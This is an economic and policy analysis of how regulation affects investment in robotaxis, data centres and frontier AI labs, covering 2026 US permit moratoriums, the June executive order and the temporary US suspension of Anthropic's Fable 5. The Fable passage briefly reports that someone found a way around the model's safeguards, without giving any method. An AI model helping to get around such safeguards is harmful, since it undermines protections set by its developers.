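In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise paused its service nationwide. The company later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash, according to Associated Press' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

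California already required permits and used its power to suspend them, but regulators depended on companies to report accidents honestly, which was an important weakness in its oversight.

GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024). For more than a year after the pause, GM executives said they were still committed to the business. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxis. Chief executive Mary Barra blamed the time and expense of expanding and an "increasingly competitive market" (Fortune, 2024). GM expected the decision to save it more than $1 billion a year.

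Barra didn't blame regulators, but her reasons are connected to the accident. While Cruise's taxis were off the road, they earned nothing and competitors had time to pull ahead. Still, Cruise was already losing a lot of money before the crash. The accident probably made an expensive project harder to justify, and GM might have abandoned it eventually anyway.

Alphabet's Waymo kept operating and expanding after Cruise stopped. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A widely shared video had also shown one trying to get past police holding back traffic. The ban will last until Waymo fixes the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

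Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state, although the order covered only California. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars can still use ordinary streets, so most of the service can continue. The restriction is less than a month old, so it is too early to tell whether Waymo will invest less.

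California took away all of Cruise's driverless permits but only part of Waymo's. One likely reason is that Waymo's problem was limited to freeways, so officials could restrict freeway driving alone. Trust probably mattered too, because a regulator can safely impose a narrow restriction only if it believes what the company says about the rest of its operations.

### The internet grew under light rules

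The commercial internet is the best evidence that weak oversight does not necessarily drive investment away. Congress and the Clinton administration deliberately kept the rules light. A 1996 law, now called Section 230, protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. In 1997 the administration said the private sector should lead and governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions on online commerce. Traffic on the main US networks grew from about one terabyte a month at the end of 1990 to at least 20,000 at the end of 2000.

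Investors still lost a great deal when the dotcom boom ended. The Nasdaq index, which included many internet companies, fell by more than three quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. But people kept using the internet, and Congress didn't replace the light rules with strict ones. Investment returned to the industry within a few years.

The internet's rapid growth under light rules doesn't prove that the rules caused it. Computers were getting cheaper and the web was new and useful, so the internet would probably have grown quickly under somewhat stricter rules too. The rules were also fairly clear. Section 230 made it clear in advance that most lawsuits against companies over users' posts would fail. Without such a law, companies would have had to wait for the courts to decide.

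The early internet was also unlikely to cause a sudden disaster. A badly run website could lose customers' money or personal data, but it rarely put anyone's life at risk. Harms such as the loss of privacy built up slowly, and governments mostly dealt with them later. By the time the GDPR took effect, the largest internet companies were already rich enough to pay for compliance.

### Why some industries recovered

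Demand affected recovery more than the severity of the losses did. Railways, telecoms and the internet recovered because people kept wanting more of what they sold. US nuclear construction didn't recover, partly because utilities already had more power plants than they needed. Gene therapy took longer to recover than the internet because it first needed treatments that worked.

An earlier British railway boom also shows how much investors' returns depend on demand. In the 1830s Parliament approved lines that promoters expected to cost about £50 million. The lines cost about £75 million, and their shares fell so far that many owners sold at a loss. But these lines connected the largest cities, and by the mid-1840s they were profitable. Investors as a whole earned more than they could have elsewhere. Many of the lines approved a few years later served smaller places or duplicated existing routes,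 so they had less traffic to help them recover.

An accident is also more likely to hurt a whole industry when its companies share the technology that failed. The damage from Gelsinger's death was harder to contain because other researchers used similar viruses, and their patients faced some of the same risks. The damage was easier to limit to one company in the cases of Cruise and WorldCom, because Cruise's customers could switch to Waymo and other companies could use or buy WorldCom's network.

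Investors can lose money on assets that are useful to others. British railway shareholders never got the returns they hoped for, but the country kept a national network. Bankrupt telecoms companies left behind fibre that others could use. GM lost most of what it had spent on Cruise, although it planned to keep developing self-driving technology for personal cars.

How long an asset lasts determines whether its owner can wait for demand to recover. A railway or a fibre cable can still be valuable after seven years of weak demand, but Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. If a glut in AI computing lasted as long as the fibre glut is roughly estimated to have lasted, the buildings and power connections would still be useful, but most of the money would have been spent on chips that were worn out or obsolete by the time demand recovered.

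## How much data centre capacity the building restrictions can delay

During 2026, American states, counties and cities adopted many restrictions on data centres, most of them temporary. On 3 November voters backed limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia that Yicai cited. They also elected several governors who had promised to stop approving new sites. Estimates published around the election put between a third and a half of planned capacity in places that might restrict it. Much less will open late, because a restriction delays only projects that need the blocked approval before the restriction ends.

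### Restrictions as of December 2026

Local moratoriums spread first. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, usually while officials wrote standards. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, counted more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions.

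Many of the early moratoriums applied where there were no data centre projects to stop. Four Indiana counties had adopted one by April, and none of them had a data centre. Maine nearly passed the first statewide ban before its governor vetoed it, but developers planned less than 5 megawatts there, about 0.5% of a one-gigawatt campus. Both examples come from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). All three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks sites through satellite images and local filings and sells the results to technology companies and investors.

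The restrictions in the table below matter more, because several cover whole states with large projects. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) provides the details for Oregon, and DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* provides those for Loudoun County.

| Place | Restriction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Pause on new hyperscale data centres | In force for up to a year |
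| Oregon | Freeze on state land, extended on 9 October to air and water-discharge permits | In force until 1 July 2027 |
| Texas | Pause on grid connections from 3 August | Tied to an audit, with findings due on 10 December |
| Texas | Freeze on environmental permits from 21 September | Ended in mid-November |
| Pennsylvania | Developers must fund their own energy infrastructure, meet environmental standards and get local consent | In force |
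| Loudoun County, Virginia | Pause on new applications | Board voted for it in September |
| Monterey Park, California | Permanent ban | 88% of voters approved it |

The November elections will probably add to this list. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) reports that new governors in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Michigan and New Mexico campaigned on stopping or pausing construction, and that the winners in New York and Oregon promised to extend their states' existing pauses. It also cites a Bloomberg Economics count of 46 local measures that had passed or were on track to pass, at least 17 of them outright bans on large sites. Ballotpedia's total is lower, at 41, probably because the two counts use different definitions.

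### Texas froze permits for less than eight weeks

Texas has nearly 30% of the US data centre capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2028, so its rules affect the national total more than any other state's. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's grid and paused new connections during the audit. Developers that failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on neighbours could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

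By then, companies had asked to connect an estimated 474 GW to the Texas grid (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The state's record demand is about 85 GW. Most of these requests will never become data centres. In April, when the queue was about 410 GW, Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 GW of it as phantom demand. The research group BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 49.8 GW is nearly three times the Texas capacity SemiAnalysis expects in 2028, so much of it was probably due after 2028 or unlikely to open at all.

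On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop approving data centre permits too. The agency handles air pollution and stormwater, so this freeze also affected developers who planned to run their own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid.

The agency didn't fully stop permitting data centres after Abbott's pause. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks, including 11 approvals of stormwater coverage. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them, and that the agency had approved none. The agency later said it had suspended the permits the groups had found, and it shut down its automated filing system.

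Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. On 13 November his office told the agency that the grid operator, ERCOT, had finished collecting information on how data centres affect communities, and the agency resumed normal permit reviews. The notice concerned environmental permits, whereas Abbott had paused grid connections until the audit was complete. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint from The Texas Tribune, reports that ERCOT will deliver the audit's findings on 10 December and that electricity regulators will discuss them a week later.

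Hinojosa promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature protects Texans (Bickerton, *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*, 2026). She takes office in January, so developers have about two months to get permits under Abbott. Her moratorium would reportedly exempt projects already under construction (EconoTimes, *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028*, 2026). That gives developers a strong reason to start building early, as wind companies did before their tax credit expired.

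### Why the estimates differ

The estimates below differ mainly in which states and years they include. The last is from *AI Data Center Boom Set for Upheaval After US Election Rout* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, 2026).

| Source | Capacity counted | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz Trade, a credit insurer | North American additions planned by 2030 that are in Texas, Georgia or Ohio | 33% |
| Bloomberg, using data from the research company Cleanview | Pending US capacity in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction | About 40% |
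| SemiAnalysis, before the vote | US capacity due in 2028 in states where at least one candidate wanted a pause | About 48% |
| Bloomberg, after the vote | Proposed US additions in states where winning Democrats wanted tougher regulation | Half |

Texas accounts for most of the capacity in these figures. Yicai reports that Allianz Trade counts 25.9 GW there, 6.0 GW in Georgia and 4.0 GW in Ohio. Without Texas, Allianz Trade's 33% figure would fall to about 9%.

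The estimates also group together very different promises. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants a "conditional moratorium" on projects unless they pay the full cost of utility upgrades, use only union labour, operate openly and meet the state's environmental standards, according to Capstone's *This Year's Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*. A developer willing to accept those terms could keep building. In Pennsylvania, which Bloomberg includes in its half, developers can also get approval by meeting conditions.

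The estimates aren't fully independent. Yicai's account of the Allianz report gives the same figures for 2027 and 2028 that SemiAnalysis published three weeks earlier. Yicai's account also describes the Texas permit freeze as still in force on 22 November, nine days after the freeze ended.

These percentages measure the share of capacity in places where politicians have restricted data centres or promised to. They include any projects that no longer need anything from those politicians, so they are not forecasts of delay.

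### From planned capacity to late capacity

To estimate how much capacity will be late, start with everything planned in the restricted area and take away the projects that can go ahead anyway:

late capacity = planned capacity − capacity already permitted or exempt − capacity that can wait

A pause in approvals delays a project only if the project needs the approval before the pause ends. Suppose a county stops rezoning land from January through June. A developer that needs rezoning by the end of April will be two months late if officials approve it as soon as the pause ends. A developer that needs it in September will lose no time, even though the same estimate of capacity at risk includes both projects.

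In September, SemiAnalysis estimated how much data centre capacity could be delayed by the local restrictions it tracked. About 20 GW was in places with restrictions, but only 1.5 GW (7.5%) faced a delay. Most of the rest already had protections or would not need the affected approval until after the pause expired. On 1 November, Barkin and colleagues wrote that this conclusion still held, but warned that the newer restrictions were broader.

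The 7.5% figure describes mostly short local pauses at a time when many of the affected projects were well advanced, so it can't be applied to every restriction. A longer pause affects more projects, and a statewide freeze can block approvals that counties don't control.

### Little of the 2027 capacity is exposed

SemiAnalysis expects 33.8 GW of data centre capacity to open in 2027 in the 20 states with the most new capacity. About three quarters of it is already under construction, which leaves about 8.5 GW not yet started. If 40% of this is in states whose new governors promised a pause, in line with the Bloomberg figure, about 3.4 GW could open late, or 10% of the total. This assumes that none of these projects already has its permits or can wait out a pause and still open on time.

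The September ratio gives a lower figure. Forty per cent of 33.8 GW is 13.5 GW, and 7.5% of that is 1 GW. The restrictions could therefore delay roughly 1 to 3.4 GW of the capacity due in 2027.

A data centre under construction may still need a permit for its power supply. A Texas developer that has put up the walls but has no air permit for its gas turbines could end up with an empty building, and it has little time to get the permit before an opening due in 2027. The exemption Hinojosa reportedly plans would protect such a project only if it covered the turbines as well as the building.

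*Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an earlier, much higher estimate that 10 to 15 GW of the 2027 capacity was at risk of delay. That range is hard to attribute to building restrictions because electricity shortages and AI rules were raised as separate concerns in the same discussion.

### The 2028 total depends on how long Texas pauses

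SemiAnalysis forecasts 62.2 GW of new US capacity in 2028, and developers haven't started building most of it. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated that if every candidate for governor who wanted a pause won, about 30 GW of this capacity would be in states whose governors wanted one. If the less restrictive candidate won every race, the figure would be 5.7 GW, mostly in Ohio and Oregon, where both candidates favoured some kind of pause. Hinojosa's win alone added about 18 GW to the lower figure, so the result was much closer to 30 GW than to 5.7 GW.

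How much of the Texas capacity would be late depends on when projects need their permits. Suppose Hinojosa's pause starts on 1 February 2027, no project is exempt, and the state approves every waiting permit on the day the pause ends. Suppose also that the 18 GW would have opened at an even rate during 2028, or 1.5 GW a month. The pause might last until the end of May, when the regular legislative session finishes, or until the end of August, around when new laws would take effect. Typical build times are 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), although large campuses often take longer.

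| Pause ends | Time from permit to opening | Capacity late | Average delay | Capacity moved to 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | 12 months | 6 GW | 2 months | 0 |
| 31 August | 12 months | 10.5 GW | 3.5 months | 0 |
| 31 May | 18 months | 6 GW | 2 months | 0 |
| 31 August | 18 months | 7.5 GW | 4.5 months | 7.5 GW |

In three of the four cases, every delayed project still opens in 2028, so the pause wouldn't change the annual total. In the fourth, the affected projects couldn't open until March 2029, which would move 7.5 GW, or 12% of the 2028 forecast, into 2029.

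These figures are probably too high in one respect, because some developers will get their permits before February or be exempt. However, they leave out the time agencies will need to clear months of applications, which would increase the delay. In the third case, the late projects would open on 1 December 2028, so a backlog of just over a month would push some of them into 2029.

The forecast may also be too high. Goldman Sachs counted 2.2 GW of US additions in the first quarter of 2026 and expected another 11.5 GW in the rest of the year, according to the American Public Power Association. The 62.2 GW forecast for 2028 is about four and a half times that year's total, though the two firms may count capacity differently. If many projects are late for other reasons, a Texas pause will delay less capacity than the table suggests, because a project running a year late can often wait six months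 for a permit without finishing any later.

### Comparing a pause with a bill

A developer can often meet a condition by spending money, for example on a grid upgrade or a cooling system that uses less water, or by publishing information it would rather keep secret. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about candidates who want only conditions, because projects could still be approved.

A short pause can cost a developer less than a strict condition. For example, a data centre might cost $10 billion to build and equip and be worth $11.5 billion when it opens. At a 10% discount rate, a seven-month delay lowers the present value of the developer's $1.5 billion gain by about $80 million if it has spent nothing yet. If it has already spent $2 billion, the delay postpones a net return of $3.5 billion and costs about $190 million. A condition that adds $300 million to the cost of the data centre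 would be more expensive in both cases.

This assumes that the tenant waits and that everyone knows when the pause will end. If the tenant leaves, the developer may lose the whole project, and it can't prevent that by offering the state more money. Lenders may also refuse to fund construction without knowing when the permit will come. Pauses therefore hurt most when officials keep extending them, as the governors of New York and Oregon have promised to do.

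So far, developers have often been able to meet the new terms, and some terms have become easier. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in September, Texas regulators dropped a proposed non-refundable fee for connecting to the grid and gave developers more time to meet deadlines. Sina Finance reported that the bank UBS thought in August that construction was unlikely to stop but that companies would have to change how they build. Allianz Trade finds that opposition has mostly raised costs and lengthened schedules. It warns that around 2028, opposition could begin to limit how much companies can build if Texas and New York make their pauses stricter.

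Hyperscalers can afford these extra costs, while smaller developers and projects without secured power are the most vulnerable. A condition meant to protect residents could therefore leave more of the market to the largest companies, even if total capacity hardly changes.

### Do permits delay more than power and equipment?

Some people argue that regulation now slows data centres more than technology does. Adding up the months lost to each cause would not test this, because delays can overlap. A data centre opens when the last of its building, power and chips is ready. If a utility needs 24 months to connect a site and a county pauses its building permit for eight of those months, the developer may lose no extra time. The pause delays the opening only if it makes the building the last part to be ready or stops the developer from starting another slow step.

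Getting power is often the slowest step in building a data centre. Utilities think they will deliver it about two years later than hyperscalers expect, according to Energy Central's *The 2026 Data Center Power Report*. Bloom Energy, which produced the report, sells on-site power systems and so benefits from worries about the grid. But Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* also describes slow grid connections as a major problem, and adds that most new projects have first-time developers, who are more likely to run late.

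In November 2025, Morgan Stanley projected that US data centres would be 44 GW short of power through 2028. Its analysts thought alternatives to the usual grid connection could reduce the gap to about 13 GW, according to *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power*. EconoTimes reports another estimate from the bank, of 32 GW by 2028. Even the lowest figure, 13 GW, is well above the 7.5 GW that the longer Texas pause might push into 2029, and almost nine times the 1.5 GW that local restrictions were delaying in September.

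Equipment usually causes shorter delays at individual sites. The neocloud Nebius and its developer planned to finish the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data centre in four months. Late suppliers added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical systems delayed it further. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11 months, which was still fast for the industry. At a Texas site that Core Scientific was building for CoreWeave, the company blamed delays on bad weather, permits and a redesign of Nvidia's chips, and SemiAnalysis suspects that an exploding transformer also contributed. Gas turbines are a bigger obstacle, with waits of several years.

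Bloomberg reported in April, using data from the research company Sightline Climate, that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW of data centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2026 was under construction. It pointed to shortages of Chinese electrical parts, and other outlets turned the report into a claim that companies had cancelled half of the year's data centres. SemiAnalysis replied that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that its forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, but its satellite images are better evidence of construction than press releases. Claims about regulation call for the same caution, because neither a moratorium nor a transformer shortage explains why a project didn't open in 2026 if it was never going to open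 that year.

Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of a delay. The site needed its own power, so the developer applied to run two groups of gas turbines. According to the application, each group would emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. State officials found that the two could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. Meanwhile, the developer hadn't secured the turbines. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

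The fuel cells still needed gas, but the site had no pipeline. In March the state had refused to let one cross its land. Federal officials then objected that the pipeline company lacked a historic preservation approval, and in May they opened a full review. In June Oracle still told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029.

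Permits caused much of this delay, but the project needed so many because it depended on a new pipeline and its own power plant. A campus with a grid connection would have avoided most of them. A shortage of grid power can therefore lengthen permitting by pushing developers to build their own power plants, which need more approvals. Grid connections also depend partly on regulation, since regulators set the rules for the queue and decide who pays for new lines.

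How much a pause delays construction also depends on where it applies. Goldman Sachs expects power to be tightest in the Mid-Atlantic, the Northwest and the middle of the country, where some regions may have to turn data centres away. It expects only slightly tighter supply in Texas and Georgia, two of the states whose new governors promised pauses. A freeze in Oregon may hold up projects that would have had to wait for electricity anyway. Developers in Texas have a better chance of getting power on time, so a long pause there is more likely to delay a site's opening.

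Up to 2027, shortages of power and equipment affect more capacity than building restrictions do, so the claim is probably wrong for the country as a whole. It could be right for Texas in 2028, and could become right elsewhere if utilities catch up with demand while states keep extending their pauses.

### Did local opposition cause $260 billion of cancellations?

In 2026, developers cancelled at least $260 billion of US data centre projects that had met local opposition, according to EconoTimes. Its article says that opposition "accompanied" the cancellations, which is weaker than saying it caused them. McGuireWoods estimates that local restrictions blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects.

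The $260 billion also doesn't show how much capacity the country lost. Cloudburst, a planned campus in Texas, would provide 1.2 GW for a little over $10 billion. If the cancelled projects cost about the same per gigawatt, $260 billion would be about 31 GW. But Cloudburst's figure may leave out the chips. If it does, and the $260 billion includes them, the total would be about 11 GW, assuming chips and networking make up 65% of the cost, as they do in Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending.

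Opposition caused a cancellation only if the developer would otherwise have built the data centre, and many of the cancelled projects were unlikely to be built anyway. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that opponents often defeat speculative proposals with no equipment on order and no grid connection agreement, but rarely stop a well-funded project outright. For example, Oracle's New Mexico campus met strong opposition and is years late, but Oracle hasn't abandoned it.

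To measure the effect of opposition, researchers would need to compare opposed projects with similar unopposed ones. If developers cancelled 80 of every 100 opposed projects and 70 of every 100 similar unopposed ones, opposition would account for only 10 of the 80 cancellations, or about $33 billion of the $260 billion. If they cancelled only 20 of the unopposed projects, it would account for 60 of the 80, or $195 billion. EconoTimes gives no such comparison, so the share that opposition caused is unknown and could fall outside this range.

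Individual cases can give better evidence. If a developer had a tenant, financing and a power agreement but withdrew days after a county refused to rezone the land, opposition probably caused the withdrawal. If the developer had already lost its tenant, the refusal may have made no difference.

The total could also miss some of the damage. In August, Morgan Stanley told investors to assess local resistance as carefully as land, power or labour, according to Fortune (2026). Developers who follow that advice will avoid the counties with the strongest opposition before announcing a project, so the projects they give up there will never appear in a count of cancellations.

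## How rules on AI models and chips affect investment

Rules on AI models affect data centres through the labs that lease them, unlike a county's refusal of a permit, which stops a data centre directly. If a lab has to release a model later or sell it to fewer customers, it earns less and signs fewer leases, and its cloud provider eventually buys fewer chips.

A lot of capital spending now depends on the sales of a few labs. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had committed to spend $900 billion on computing, including $70 billion in the next 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Anthropic can therefore pay for its computing only if its sales keep growing or investors keep supplying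 money.

Anthropic held $131 billion in cash in October and raised about $79 billion more in the share sale, which together would cover next year's computing bill three times. A rule that interrupts sales for a few weeks won't make it miss rent payments on its data centres, but one that slows its growth for years could, and the owners would then need other tenants.

The cost of a delay depends on how long a model stays ahead of its competitors. Suppose a new model earns a lab $500 million a month more than its older models would, and a rival overtakes it on a fixed date six months away. Holding the model back for 30 days costs the lab $500 million, a sixth of the $3 billion in extra revenue it would have earned. During the delay, the lab can use its chips to run older models or train the next one. If the government reviews the model while the lab is still testing it, the delay may cost nothing.

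Limiting who may use a model reduces its revenue while the limit lasts. Compliance work, such as audits and paperwork, costs a large lab little relative to its sales but can be a serious burden for a start-up. Legal liability is the hardest cost to predict, because a company may not know what counts as reasonable care until a court decides.

### The June order and the withdrawn models

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.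 An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Officials cannot use the section of the order that sets up the framework to create mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with the more restricted Mythos 5. Three days later, it received an export control directive from the US government that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

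The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The US government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this early cooperation did not protect Anthropic from being stopped later.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 began to return the next day with a new filter, while the government at first cleared Mythos 5 only for US organisations, according to MLex (2026).

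At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default" but was the best way to reach more customers within weeks. The general release followed 13 days later, on 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

### Is this licensing without a licensing law?

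*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary only in name, because OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional after the government had shut off a competitor's best models. GPT-5.6 went into general release only after the administration reportedly gave a "green light".

The administration's defenders can point out that the order disclaims licensing and that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted. An article in the law and policy journal Just Security argued that mandatory licensing would need a law the order doesn't invoke, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it without one.

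The government was able to stop Anthropic without a licensing law by using export control law, which covers giving technology to foreigners. Anthropic's quickest way to comply was to cut off Americans too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A lab with such checks might lose only its foreign customers under a similar directive.

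"Licensing" fairly describes the government's power over these two labs, but two cases don't show that every new model needs approval. The arrangement is also less predictable than a normal licence, which usually comes with published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also wrote the think tank's article.

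According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), this uncertainty explains why some companies that had welcomed Trump's light approach began to miss the previous administration's rules. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release and export could themselves slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. Another article in Just Security argues instead that the order built a good testing system and should have made it mandatory.

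### What the withdrawal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year when it launched Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. At that rate, it would bring in about $2.4 billion over the 19 days its two new models were off, mostly from models that stayed available. If between 5% and 20% of sales depended on the two new models, the withdrawal cost Anthropic roughly $120 million to $490 million in revenue. Both percentages are guesses, and the loss would be smaller if customers switched to an older Claude model.

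No such loss is visible in Anthropic's growth. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, puts its annualized sales at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion in July. Had Anthropic kept growing at its average rate from the end of 2025 to 9 June, it would have reached $65 billion around 10 July. These figures rule out a collapse in sales, but they are too rough to rule out a loss of a few hundred million dollars.

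Growth did slow in the third quarter, after Fable 5 came back. Mowshowitz blames stronger rivals, some unpopular models and possibly the time of year. He also mentions Anthropic's policy of storing Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic has acknowledged that the policy has "real costs". This voluntary safety measure may therefore have reduced Anthropic's sales more than the government's directive did.

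Investors reacted only a little. A contract that tracks Anthropic's expected share price fell 3.7%, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. Open interest in the contract was only $8.6 million, so its price is weak evidence of what large investors thought. If Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion at the time, the drop would equal a loss of $37 billion, far more than 19 days of sales, which would mean that investors mainly feared future restrictions.

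FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares one forecaster's estimates from before and after the directive. The median forecast for revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion a year. The chance of a share sale by that month fell from 88% to 78%, and the pessimistic valuation fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. It recovered to about $720 billion when the government lifted the controls. These estimates are judgements rather than measured effects, but they suggest that the directive mostly widened the range of possible outcomes rather than worsening the average one.

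In November Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. Investors already knew what had happened in June. Anthropic had also warned in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026) and that its views on safety could attract "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). These risks may have lowered the share price, but they didn't stop Anthropic from raising money.

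There is no sign of lower spending either. In October, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and three weeks later Ortutay put them at $900 billion. The hyperscalers also raised their 2026 spending plans between January and October. A temporary block on one lab's newest models was probably too short and too narrow to change plans that run for years.

### What the new Congress could change

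Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The proposals from 2026 still give a good idea of the options.

The most detailed proposal is a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

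Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care generally lets someone sue a company for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. It could cost careful companies little, or a great deal if courts expected precautions that nobody had thought necessary when the companies released their models.

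Support for some power to block models is broad. Anthropic supports such a power if Congress creates it by law and the process is fair, transparent and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. It regards two other bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address these problems. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) suggests that this act could become the country's first comprehensive law on the most advanced models.

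The dispute over state laws is harder to settle. California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Complying with two reporting laws is not expensive for a company with Anthropic's revenue, but supporters of a federal override argue that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. A stronger argument for an override is that one large state could one day restrict a model's release, forcing the lab to either delay it everywhere or give up millions of customers.

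Opponents object that an override could remove the only binding safety rules without a comparable replacement. A three-year suspension would also give investors limited reassurance. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, it would end in mid-2030, about halfway through the life of servers bought when it began. A suspension of AI development laws also would not necessarily stop states and counties from refusing data centre permits.

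### The EU AI Act after its revisions

The European Union chose one law for all its members, the AI Act. It came into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone many of the rules on high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The table includes the new dates.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
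| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
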